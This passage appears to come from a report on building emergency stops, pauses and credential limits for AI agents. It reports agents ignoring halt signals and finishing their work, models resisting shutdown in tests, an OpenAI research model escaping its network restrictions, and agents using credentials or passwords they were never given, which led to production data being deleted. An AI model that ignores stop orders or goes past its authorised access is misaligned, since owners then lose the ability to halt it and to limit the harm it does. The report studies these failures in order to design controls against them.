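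Khan examined the timing with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, one of the five frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did. A pause in LangGraph therefore blocks later steps but not the rest of the current one.

It is harder to tell how often this matters in practice. Khan wrote ten tasks in which a model could combine an action that needs approval with others that don't. GPT-4o combined them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The other actions in these tasks only looked up information, and in more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time. The gap may rarely cause harm in everyday use, but an owner can't rely on a model to keep these actions separate.

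Resuming an agent can also repeat actions. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming restarted the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action that came before the approval request in that step took effect twice. A customer could receive two refunds, for example. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work.

A resumed agent may also rely on outdated assumptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request while the agent was working. The agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the new request with what they had already done. If the owner edits the shared folder during a pause, the assistant is likely to make similar mistakes unless it rereads the files.

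Machine builders guard against movement during a category 2 stop by cutting the power if the motor moves. An agent's pause could work the same way, with any attempt to change something triggering a category 0 stop. The owner still needs a separate emergency stop, because anything that bypasses the pause can use the agent's credentials, which remain valid.

### Moving 4,000 messages between accounts

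Suppose the owner asks the assistant to move 4,000 messages from an old mail account to a new one at a different provider. No single command can move a message between providers, so the assistant has to copy each message to the new account and delete it from the old one. If each action takes one call, the job takes 8,000 calls.

If the assistant copies every message before deleting any, a cut at any point between the first call and the last leaves duplicates but loses no mail. The number of duplicates rises to 4,000 as the assistant copies the messages and falls back to zero as it deletes the originals, so a cut at a random point between calls leaves about 2,000 on average. If the assistant copies and deletes one message at a time, a cut never leaves more than one duplicate.

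Deleting first is much more dangerous. The assistant would read a message into memory, delete the original and then write the message to the new account. If the cut comes between the deletion and the write, the only copy is in the stopped program's memory. This puts one message at risk if the assistant moves them one at a time, but it could lose all 4,000 if the assistant deletes all the originals first. The old provider may keep deleted mail in a trash folder, but the assistant shouldn't depend on that.

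An assistant moving 4,000 messages to a new account can be stopped after any call without losing mail if it deletes only messages it has already copied. No mail is lost as long as every message is in the old account, the new account or both. This condition holds at the start, when every message is in the old account. Copying a message removes nothing, so the condition still holds. Deleting a message from the old account preserves the condition only if that message is already in the new one. An assistant that deletes before copying therefore breaks the condition with its first deletion.

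A cut can also come in the middle of a tool call. If it interrupts a copy, the new account may or may not have the message, but the old one still does. The assistant must confirm that the copy arrived before it deletes the original, because sending the request doesn't guarantee that the message was copied.

The uncertainty matters again when someone restarts the job. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* points out that an agent can safely repeat a read, but repeating a call that has already taken effect can duplicate the operation. The assistant should therefore search the new account for the message before copying it again. It can search by the identifier that most emails carry in their headers.

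The harness must preserve the order too. If the model requests a copy and a deletion together and the harness runs them in parallel, the deletion may finish first. Khan's results suggest a worse case, in which copying to the new account needs approval but deleting from the old one doesn't. The harness would then hold the copy for approval while the deletion went ahead.

### Every interruption point should be a safe state

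The mail example leads to a general rule that an agent task should be in a safe state wherever it can be interrupted. Owners need this even if they always choose a gentle stop, because many interruptions happen without anyone ordering them. *ResearchGym* lists rate limits, network failures, machine crashes and spending limits among the causes of interruption in long runs. Werner and colleagues likewise tell machine designers to plan for a power failure at any time and not to treat it as a fault. The rule also lets a person stop an agent without first working out what it is doing, as ISO requires for machines.

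In many tasks, following the rule means creating the replacement before removing the original. For example, the assistant should buy the new subscription before it cancels the old one. If it is interrupted between the two steps, the firm pays for two plans for a while, which is better than having none.

Some tasks have no order of steps that makes them safe to interrupt at every point. For example, stopping the assistant while the shared folder is open for the accountant leaves the folder exposed. A link that expires after an hour limits the harm because it closes the folder even if the assistant has stopped, just as a spring brake holds a raised load when the power fails.

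The owner also has to decide what counts as harm. Duplicate newsletters are a nuisance, but if the firm is moving mail because a former employee can still read the old account, every message left there is a leak. Copying messages before deleting them prevents loss but leaves the originals readable in the meantime, so the owner should block the former employee's access before the move begins.

The rule also works only if the agent acts on the right data. In the Claude Code incident, building the new test copy first would not have protected the live project, because the script would still have followed the links into the live project when it deleted the old copy.

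### Choosing a stop for each task

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends responses that range from slowing an agent down and pausing it to isolating and terminating it. It cites AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework that starts by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with an irreversible kill switch. These responses sensibly become more forceful as the problem becomes more serious, but the damage they cause also depends on the task. Killing an agent can be harmless in one task and leave the firm without a subscription in another.

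The person who sets up a task should therefore choose its emergency stop in advance, and offer the pause as a separate control. For the office assistant, suitable choices could be:

| Task or situation | Stop | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving newsletters | Category 0 | Some newsletters still in the inbox |
| Moving mail one message at a time, copying first | Category 0 | At most one duplicate |
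| Switching subscriptions | Category 1, monitored | Two plans for a short time, if the assistant buys before it cancels |
| Paying suppliers from a list the owner has checked | Category 1 after the current payment | Unpaid suppliers, whom the record identifies |
| Paying suppliers when an account number may be wrong | Category 0 | A payment whose outcome the owner must check with the bank |
| Drafting replies for the owner to review | Category 2 for a change of instructions | Drafts that rely on outdated information |
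| Any task in which the agent is destroying data | Category 0 | Unfinished work, which is better than further loss |

The two rows on paying suppliers show that the right stop can change during a task. A single emergency button can handle this if the first press starts the monitored category 1 stop and a second press triggers category 0. Where each further call could cause serious harm, the first press should trigger category 0.

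### Where the analogy with machines is weak

Friction eventually brings a motor to rest after it loses power, but a half-finished software change stays half-finished until someone repairs it, and other programs may act on it in the meantime. If a category 0 stop interrupts the assistant halfway through updating prices in a shared spreadsheet, the firm's invoicing program may bill customers at a mix of old and new prices.

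Databases can prevent this with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the connection breaks before the transaction is complete, the database discards the partial changes. However, an ordinary transaction covers a single database and can't include an email or a change at another company's service, so an agent that works across several services needs the safe ordering shown in the mail example.

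Stopped software can also block other people's access, because programs often lock a file or an account so that nobody else can change it while they work. If the assistant suspends customers' access to their accounts during an update, a category 0 stop can leave them locked out. A category 2 stop keeps them locked out for as long as the pause lasts. A lock that expires on its own solves this problem, but someone else may then change the records before the assistant resumes, so the assistant has to obtain a new lock and read the records again.

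A stop may also interrupt a service that others depend on. If an agent forwards urgent customer messages to the staff on duty, blocking its tool calls prevents those messages from reaching anyone. A safe state then has to include a substitute, such as a person watching the inbox or a simpler program that forwards everything. Similarly, ISO notes that a magnetic chuck may have to stay on during a stop, because the magnet holds the workpiece in place. According to *The Law of Stop*, even when a US federal court halts a workplace operation that poses an imminent danger, the shutdown must be "effected in a safe and orderly manner".

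Finally, a single switch can often cut the power to a whole machine, while an agent's credentials work at many services, which may not all reject them at the same moment. Blocking the agent at only some services can be worse than not blocking it at all. Suppose the new mail account starts rejecting copies while the old one still accepts deletions. An assistant that doesn't confirm each copy would go on deleting messages it had failed to move. If a stop can't reach every service at once, it should block deletions first.

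## How a stop order reaches a running agent

A stop order can act on the model, the harness, the gateway, the credential issuer or the computing infrastructure. In that order, the owner of the small firm could type "stop" into the chat, press a button that ends the loop, block the assistant's calls before they reach the mail service, disable its login or shut down the computers it depends on. A gateway is a server that checks an agent's tool calls and forwards them to the services. A credential issuer grants keys and tokens and can withdraw them.

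The five places differ in what they can halt and in stop latency, the time from the decision to stop until the agent causes no new effects. If a script the agent launched keeps running after the agent stops, stop latency includes the time until the script ends.

### A message to the model

A stop order typed into the chat reaches the model only when the harness includes it in the next model request. If a tool is running, the harness may hold the message until the tool returns. The order does not by itself stop the agent, because the model's next reply may contain another tool call. Sub-agents receive the order only if the main agent passes it on.

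Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often models comply with the Recuse Signal, a proposed standard in which a server sends visiting agents one line in a fixed format and a notice in plain language. It depends on cooperation, like robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. A "deny" signal means that an agent should not start an operation, and a "halt" signal means that it must stop one already under way, even if its task is unfinished. After a halt, the agent should take only the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state and then report what it did. This amounts to a category 1 stop carried out by the model itself.

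Munirathinam tested halts on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini while they checked the health of a server. The agents connected through SSH, a protocol for running text commands on a remote computer, and chose their own commands to find the disk usage, memory, load and busiest programs. Munirathinam sent the halt after the first or second command. In 20 trials it appeared at the end of the command's output, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. A further 20 trials had no halt.

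The agents did not stop in any of the 40 trials with a halt. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. In all 20 trials where the halt came as a message, they mentioned it, but they tended to finish the work first. They never mentioned it when it came in the output. Putting the order where the model would notice it therefore made no difference to whether these two models stopped.

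Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 94%) when the halt signal appeared in the output of its second command, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the check in all ten of its trials that had no halt signal, so its early stops were a response to the signal.

An agent's compliance with a stop signal before a task starts is a poor guide to its compliance during the task. When Munirathinam showed agents a deny signal as they connected, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam concludes that cooperation is weaker once an agent is at work. This is true of the OpenAI models, but Gemini complied more often during the task than before it. With 20 trials in each setting, that difference could be due to chance. Other instructions can also outweigh the signal. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all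 five trials, but in only one of five when its instructions stated that the owner had authorised the check.

These models are old, but requests to stop were still unreliable with the most recent one in the paper, Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials when asked to during a simulated task. It too predates the strongest models of late 2026, so its rate may not apply to them.

Ignoring a halt in tool output is partly justified, because attackers also hide instructions there. If a model obeyed every stop order it found in an email, a spammer could halt an office assistant by sending it one. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also carried on after halts that arrived in the conversation, which this risk doesn't justify.

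### Changing the task midway

Users often want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. *When Users Change Their Mind* studies such redirection with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and a forum. For each task, a language model rewrote a complete request as an initial request and a later message that changes it. The researchers reviewed every message to make sure the task depended on it. They ran each agent on the initial request alone, counted its actions, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

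When a message added a requirement partway through a task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and allowing more actions helped little. Agents that never received a correction almost always failed the corrected task, so the messages did change what the agents did. However, these comparison runs don't show how much of the difficulty came from adapting and how much from the task itself.

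A message adding a requirement hardly changed how many actions the agents took, but it led some models to write much more text. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 extra tokens per task on average, compared with about 140 for Opus 4.5. The largest increases tended to be in tasks that the agent failed both with and without the message, which suggests that the agent was replanning without making progress.

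InterruptBench doesn't test a full stop. Its messages also leave the agent's earlier work valid, so they are easier to handle than an owner's message that the last 200 deletions were wrong.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines whether an agent that learns from rewards would learn to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns more. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If carrying earns 1 point and sorting earns 0.6, but rain interrupts half of the carrying trips and those trips earn nothing, carrying earns only 0.5 points on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

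Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to behave as if it would never be interrupted, even when it is interrupted repeatedly. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a learning algorithm meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the future reward the agent expects from action *a* in state *s*. After the agent receives reward *r* and reaches state *s′*, an algorithm called Q-learning moves the estimate towards

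*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where the maximum covers all the actions *a′* available next and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula uses the best next action even if the operator forces a different one, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses *r* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) with the action that actually follows. If the operator forced that action, its low value counts against whatever the agent did before, and the agent learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

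The proof removes one incentive to resist a stop, but it assumes the operator can already override the agent's actions. It therefore does not cover how the order arrives, what happens to calls already sent, or what state the work is left in. Orseau and Armstrong left for future research the case where an agent knows an interruption is coming and should prepare its tasks for it.

The result also applies to agents that learn from rewards as they work. A language model agent usually doesn't learn this way. Its response to a stop order depends on its earlier training and its context, and it may reason that stopping would leave its task unfinished. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

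### The harness

The harness that runs the agent's loop is ordinary code, so it can end the loop whatever the model writes. Munirathinam tested this with an interceptor that scans every tool result for the halt line and ends the loop before the model can respond. The test used a simulated task and six models from four companies. Each model had 20 runs with the interceptor, 20 in which it had to respond to the halt itself, and 10 without a halt.

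In all 120 runs with a halt, the interceptor stopped the agent before it made another tool call. It stopped none of the 60 runs without a halt. Without the interceptor, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%), 20 of them with Gemini. The models made 195 more tool calls after the halt.

The 120 successes confirm that the interceptor's code works with real models, including when a model requests several tools at once. As Munirathinam acknowledges, they don't measure behaviour, because the interceptor always ends the loop once it recognises the halt. One weakness is that the interceptor reads the order from tool results, so anyone who can put the halt line into an email could stop the office assistant. A stop button that sends an authenticated order directly to the harness would avoid this.

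The interceptor also acts only when a tool returns a result, so it would not have interrupted the script in the Claude Code incident. To stop such a script, the harness has to end the script's process and any processes it started, as well as the loop.

Sub-agents create a similar problem. If the harness lists the running sub-agents and ends them one by one, it could miss any that start after it has made the list. It is safer to give the whole job a single identifier and mark that identifier as stopped. Every sub-agent, however many levels down, then fails a check before its next model request or tool call. This works only for sub-agents whose harness makes the check. If the assistant has passed work to an agent at another company, the owner depends on that company to honour a cancellation.

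The harness also needs a rule for work in progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents the options in Inspect, the institute's software for running AI evaluations. An operator can cancel a task, drain it or pause it. Draining starts no new samples (individual test cases) but lets those under way finish. Pausing also prevents new samples from starting, and an extra option holds those already under way. Draining is a poor choice when samples take a long time. If the office assistant has given each sub-agent a year of old mail to clear out, draining would let them all finish clearing it.

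### The gateway

A gateway can block an agent even if the agent's harness has crashed or doesn't respond. It rejects new calls from the agent, its sub-agents and its scripts, but only if the calls pass through it, and many don't. For example, a coding agent deletes local files through the operating system, and the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway.

An agent whose calls suddenly fail at the gateway may treat the refusal as a fault and look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it tried to work around its credential mismatch. The gateway should therefore return a clear message that an operator has stopped the agent. The owner should also stop the harness so that the model has no further turn in which to try a workaround.

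One version of the Recuse Signal combines a block with a message in this way. It works with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Munirathinam confirmed that it could refuse an agent's attempt to create a new program and return the signal with the refusal. However, it checks only changes and certain connections, so a stopped agent could keep reading data. That may be acceptable if the danger is deletion, but not if an attacker is using the agent to copy customer records.

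The operator also has to choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Stopping one session spares other work but could miss sub-agents that run in separate sessions. Stopping the account would stop those too, but also every other agent the company runs. MuleSoft claims the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of that claim.

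### The credential issuer

Agent Kill Switch also blocks the credentials the agent needs. This can stop requests that bypass the gateway, even if the owner doesn't know how many scripts or sub-agents are running.

The delay depends on the service, since some services accept a token until it expires. The owner also has to know which credentials the agent holds. If the assistant has created an extra key for a sub-agent or found an old one in a file, that key still works after the owner disables the assistant's main login. The link it opened for the accountant needs no credential.

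Once the assistant's credentials stop working, the owner needs a separate login to close the shared folder, remove filters and check which calls took effect.

### Computing infrastructure and OpenAI's Control Room

An operator can also shut down the computer that runs the harness or cut off the computing power that runs the model. The office assistant's model runs in its provider's data centre, so the provider can halt the loop by refusing the harness's requests. However, some harnesses switch to another provider when one fails, and the loop then continues with a different model.

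OpenAI has built a stop at this level for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output, including agents in training and evaluation and jobs that use a model to process data. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model running the job. When they detect a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if Control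 Room has marked the job as stopped.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. The cache stores recent answers to save looking them up every time, so a stored "yes" can remain in use briefly after Control Room has changed the answer to "no". OpenAI is reducing the delay and aims to make the stop immediate.

The inference engine enforces the order directly, so researchers don't have to build a stop into each job, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) points out. A badly written job therefore can't omit the stop, whereas every harness that relies on an interceptor has to include one.

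If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine fails closed, meaning that it refuses all requests from the affected jobs until the service returns. According to 凤凰网, this rule covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs by November 2026, and the company was extending it to the rest. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt that research. Munirathinam made the opposite choice for the Kubernetes version of the Recuse Signal, which fails open, letting requests through so that a fault can't paralyse the whole system. That is reasonable for a signal that depends on cooperation, but an emergency stop that fails open may not work when someone needs it.

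Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public products, which run on a more centralised system with its own shutdown procedures. Control Room also stops only model output, so engineers have to separately end any program that a research agent has already launched. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox with restricted access to files and networks.

A stop could also act on the chips. According to Axios, the think tank Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence. Without one, every program on the chip would stop. This might help against a dangerous model that needs many chips, but it would stop far too many programs if the problem were one assistant deleting the wrong mail.

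### Work that survives a stop

A stop has different effects on calls already sent, sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued work, depending on where it acts:

| Where the order acts | Calls already sent | Sub-agents | Scheduled jobs | Queued work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Continue | Continue unless the agent passes the order on | Continue | Continues |
| Harness | May still take effect | Stop if they check the same stop mark | Stop only if the harness holds the schedule and suspends it | Stops if it is in the harness's own queue |
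| Gateway | Continue once the gateway has forwarded them | Keep running, but can't use tools behind the gateway | Start on time, but their calls through the gateway fail | Stops if it is waiting at the gateway |
| Credential issuer | Continue if the service has accepted them | Keep running, but can't use the disabled credential | Fail if they need that credential | Continues if the service doesn't check the credential again |
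| Computing infrastructure | Continue at outside services | Stop if they depend on the same infrastructure | Continue if they run elsewhere | Continues if the queue is elsewhere |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing is running when the owner gives the order. Suppose the assistant has arranged to clear the inbox every Monday, and the owner stops it on Friday. If the harness holds the schedule and the stop doesn't suspend it, the harness will start a new session on Monday. That session may begin with an empty context, with no record of the stop. If the mail service holds the schedule, the owner has to cancel it there.

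Queued work can continue after every credential has stopped working. When the assistant hands 200 emails to the mail service, the service may check the credential once, on receipt, and then send the emails over the next few minutes. To stop the remaining emails, the owner has to cancel them in the service's queue.

Automatic retries are another form of queued work. Software that calls an online service often repeats a failed request in case the fault is temporary. A refund request that failed just before the stop could therefore succeed on a retry just after it. Either the harness has to cancel pending retries when it stops the loop, or the gateway has to reject them.

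### How much happens before the stop

A simple estimate of the number of effects an agent causes before it stops is

*N* = *r* × (time to detect + time to decide + stop latency),

where *r* is the number of effects per second. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes a message every two seconds. The owner notices after five minutes, takes 20 seconds to decide and presses a stop button with a latency of 10 seconds. The assistant deletes 0.5 × (300 + 20 + 10) = 165 messages. A stop with no latency at all would save only five of them, whereas noticing after one minute would save 120.

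Latency matters more for fast agents. The script in the Claude Code incident deleted about 466 files a second from the live project. At that rate, a latency of 35 seconds would allow about 16,300 deletions. This illustration combines two unrelated cases, and Control Room would not have stopped the script, because the script needed no further output from the model.

OpenAI has published targets for the other two terms in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If both steps took the full time and Control Room took 35 seconds, the total would be 3,635 seconds, and latency would be less than 1% of it.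 An agent that acted once every two seconds could cause about 1,800 effects in that time.

The rule that staff pause the activity when in doubt limits how long they take to decide. An automatic stop removes that delay but causes more interruptions from false alarms. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI now pauses a run automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the live internet.

An automatic stop can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, well within OpenAI's target, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An acknowledged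 alert doesn't show that a run has ended, so staff would need a signal that does.

A problem can go undetected indefinitely. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't give the detection rate for ordinary mistakes, but an owner can't assume that monitoring will eventually catch every problem.

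Sub-agents complicate the estimate because each can have its own rate and latency. Suppose four sub-agents each delete a message every two seconds, with the same five minutes to detect the problem and 20 seconds to decide. If the stop order reaches all four within 10 seconds, they delete 660 messages in total. If one of them runs on another server and continues for an hour after the order, it deletes 0.5 × (300 + 20 + 3,600) = 1,960 messages, and the total rises to 2,455. *N* doesn't include emails already waiting in a service's queue, which go out even if the agent stops at once.

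## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

An agent can keep acting until a stop takes effect, and its credentials determine how much damage it can do in that time. Narrow credentials also limit the damage when nobody notices a problem or orders a stop.

### How an agent gets access through OAuth

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. When the owner connects the assistant to a mail account, the harness opens the mail provider's page in the owner's browser, with a list of the scopes the harness is requesting. The owner logs in and approves the list. The provider then sends the browser back to the harness with a single-use code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. In Railway's published example for its own service, this token lasts 3,600 seconds.

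The harness attaches the token to every request, and the service accepts it from any person or script that has a copy. When the token expires, the harness can get a new one with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that some applications receive at the start. The owner doesn't have to approve the renewal, so an agent can keep its access for months even if each token lasts only an hour. The owner can end the access by withdrawing approval in the account's settings, after which the provider refuses to renew the token.

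A credential can limit which actions an agent takes, which resources it reaches, how long it has access and whose identity it uses. Railway's OAuth tokens set all four limits. An application requests viewer, member or admin access, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share with it. Each access token expires after an hour. The application acts under the user's identity, so according to Railway, one that requests admin access for an ordinary member gets only member access. An owner needs to combine several of these limits, because an agent with read-only access to every project can still leak customer data, and an agent with full access to a single project can delete its database.

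### Why a revoked token may still work

A service can check with the issuer whether a token is still valid, or it can check the token by itself. Many tokens carry a digital signature that any service can verify with the issuer's public key. Sample server code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) verifies the signature and compares the token's scopes with the scope the request needs, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but a revoked token still has a valid signature, so the service accepts it until it expires.

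Railway warns its customers that when a user revokes an application's access, refresh tokens stop working immediately, but access tokens already issued can last up to an hour. An agent that deletes a message every two seconds could delete up to 1,800 messages after its owner revokes access, or 900 on average if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. With five-minute tokens, it could delete at most 150, but the harness would have to renew them 12 times as often, and an outage at the issuer would soon halt the agent's work.

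Railway's customers can also create tokens by hand for their scripts, and these stop working as soon as the customer deletes them. A long-lived token can therefore be quicker to revoke than a short-lived one, provided the owner knows that it exists. Railway doesn't offer the standard interface for revoking tokens from software. It directs customers to its dashboard, so an automatic stop would need a person for this step. To end a session of Railway's command-line tool, the customer has to log out on the machine where it is running, which doesn't help much if they have only a phone, as Yue did. Where revocation is slow, the owner should block the agent's calls at the gateway in the meantime.

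### Email: what Gmail's scopes permit

Google publishes the scopes that a program can request for Gmail. These matter most for the office assistant:

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete messages permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | No, apart from drafts | Yes | Yes | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
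| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the Gmail scope mail.google.com lets an agent permanently delete messages. Google's *Method* page for this operation warns that it can't be undone and advises developers to move mail to the trash instead. An assistant can clear out newsletters this way with gmail.modify, and the owner can check the trash afterward. Creating mail filters requires another scope, gmail.settings.basic, so an assistant without it can't leave behind a filter that keeps deleting newsletters after the assistant is stopped.

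None of Gmail's scopes lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send mail. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists three scopes that allow an agent to create a draft: gmail.compose, gmail.modify and mail.google.com. Google also accepts any of these three for sending a draft. A separate scope for Gmail add-ons also combines drafting with sending. A setup guide from the software company Verdent recommends gmail.compose for "draft creation without sending", although it also describes the scope as covering both drafting and sending.

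A gateway can let an agent draft emails without letting it send them, which Gmail's scopes cannot do. The gateway holds the Gmail token and offers the agent a tool for creating drafts but none for sending them. Google's own MCP server for Gmail limits its tools in the same way. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* tells developers to request gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, the second of which permits sending, but the server's nine tools only search, read, label and draft. The user then reviews each draft and sends it from Gmail.

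This protection depends on keeping the token away from the agent. An agent that got hold of it could probably send mail by calling Gmail's ordinary API, much as the PocketOS agent called Railway's API. The safest place for the token is a server the agent can't read.

The owner also has to watch for changes in the tools. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude's Gmail connection recently gained the ability to send. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude asks for approval before sending by default, except in a mode that relies on an automated check, and that users can disable individual tools. An owner who wants only drafts should disable the sending tool.

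Scopes are also too coarse because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, they allow a type of action without restricting its details. For example, an assistant with a billing service's refund scope can refund any amount to any customer. A gateway can check the details of each call and reject some, such as refunds above €100 or to customers who haven't asked for one.

### When there is no single smallest permission

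Security engineers advise giving a program the least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions its task requires. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that there isn't always one smallest set. Xu built tasks from groups of related operations, using Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions for each operation. One set counted as smaller than another only if the larger one allowed everything the smaller one did. After sets with a smaller sufficient alternative were ruled out, at least two sets remained in 3.2% of the Google tasks and 30 to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services, and neither allowed everything the other did.

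For example, two grants let a program read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. The read-only grant is safer for an owner who fears deletion, while an owner who fears a leak might prefer the grant that reaches fewer services. Xu's percentages describe the published tables, so working agents may face this choice more often or less often than those percentages suggest.

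Xu also had six leading models choose among grants. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, removing anything from the chosen grant would have made it insufficient or meant switching to a different kind of access. In 22%, though, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and the number of services. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

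*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents choosing tools in the middle of a task often use a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that they do so more after a temporary failure. In the tests of such failures, the first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, so the agent could try again. Instructions to prefer the weaker tool helped only a little after these failures, though additional training helped considerably. An owner who doesn't want the agent to use a powerful tool should therefore not connect it.

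### Railway's four token types

Railway's *Public API* describes four kinds of token. An account token grants all of the customer's access, across every workspace. A workspace token grants access to one workspace, and a project token grants access to one environment in one project, such as staging. An OAuth token grants whatever access the user approved for a particular application.

PocketOS's token was an account token. Abdelwahab blames Railway's process for creating tokens, which did not make the right choice obvious and made it easiest to create a token with more access than the job needed. According to the current documentation, selecting "No workspace" creates the token with the broadest access, although the label could easily suggest the opposite.

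A project token for staging could not have deleted anything in production. But PocketOS had obtained its token to manage internet domains, which a customer may need to do in production. Railway defines project tokens by the environment they can reach and mentions no limit on the actions they allow there, so a production token meant for domains might still have deleted the database. To prevent this, PocketOS would have needed a token that could change domains but not storage, or a gateway that enforced the same restriction.

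### An identity of its own

If the assistant uses the owner's login, the mail service logs its deletions as the owner's. Disabling the login would stop the assistant but also lock the owner out. If the assistant has its own account, it can have fewer permissions than the owner, and the owner can disable that account without interrupting anyone else's work.

A separate account matters even more when several people share an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it may read salary data and disclose it to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. Ideally, the agent would use only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, but OAuth has no standard way to arrange this. A small firm can come close by giving the agent an account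 that can open only files all staff may read.

Each sub-agent should have its own token, with no more access than its task requires. If several sub-agents share one token, the owner can't revoke the access of one without stopping the others. Researchers have extended OAuth with delegation tokens, which record that an agent is acting for a particular person. But *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth wasn't designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents.

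### Test systems and keys within reach

Separating the development database from the production one, as Replit did, works only if the credentials are separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production. Abdelwahab warns that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production, so an environment's name offers little protection.

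Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other members can still see that it exists and deploy code to it through Git, but they can't view its logs or its variables, which often hold passwords. An agent with an ordinary member's access could therefore deploy a program that deletes production data, even though it can't see the password the program uses.

An agent can get around limits on its credentials if it finds others it can use. In an experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Claude Code, running on GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to staging. The agent searched the machine's command history, found a database password that nobody had told it to use or said it could use, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment.

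The remedy is to run the agent in an account or container that holds only the keys its task needs, though this isn't always convenient. Railway's MCP server, for example, leaves no tokens on the user's disk, but the company recommends its command-line tool for coding agents on a user's machine. That tool stores its session on the machine, where any agent that can read the user's files can reach it.

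### How often coding agents go beyond the task

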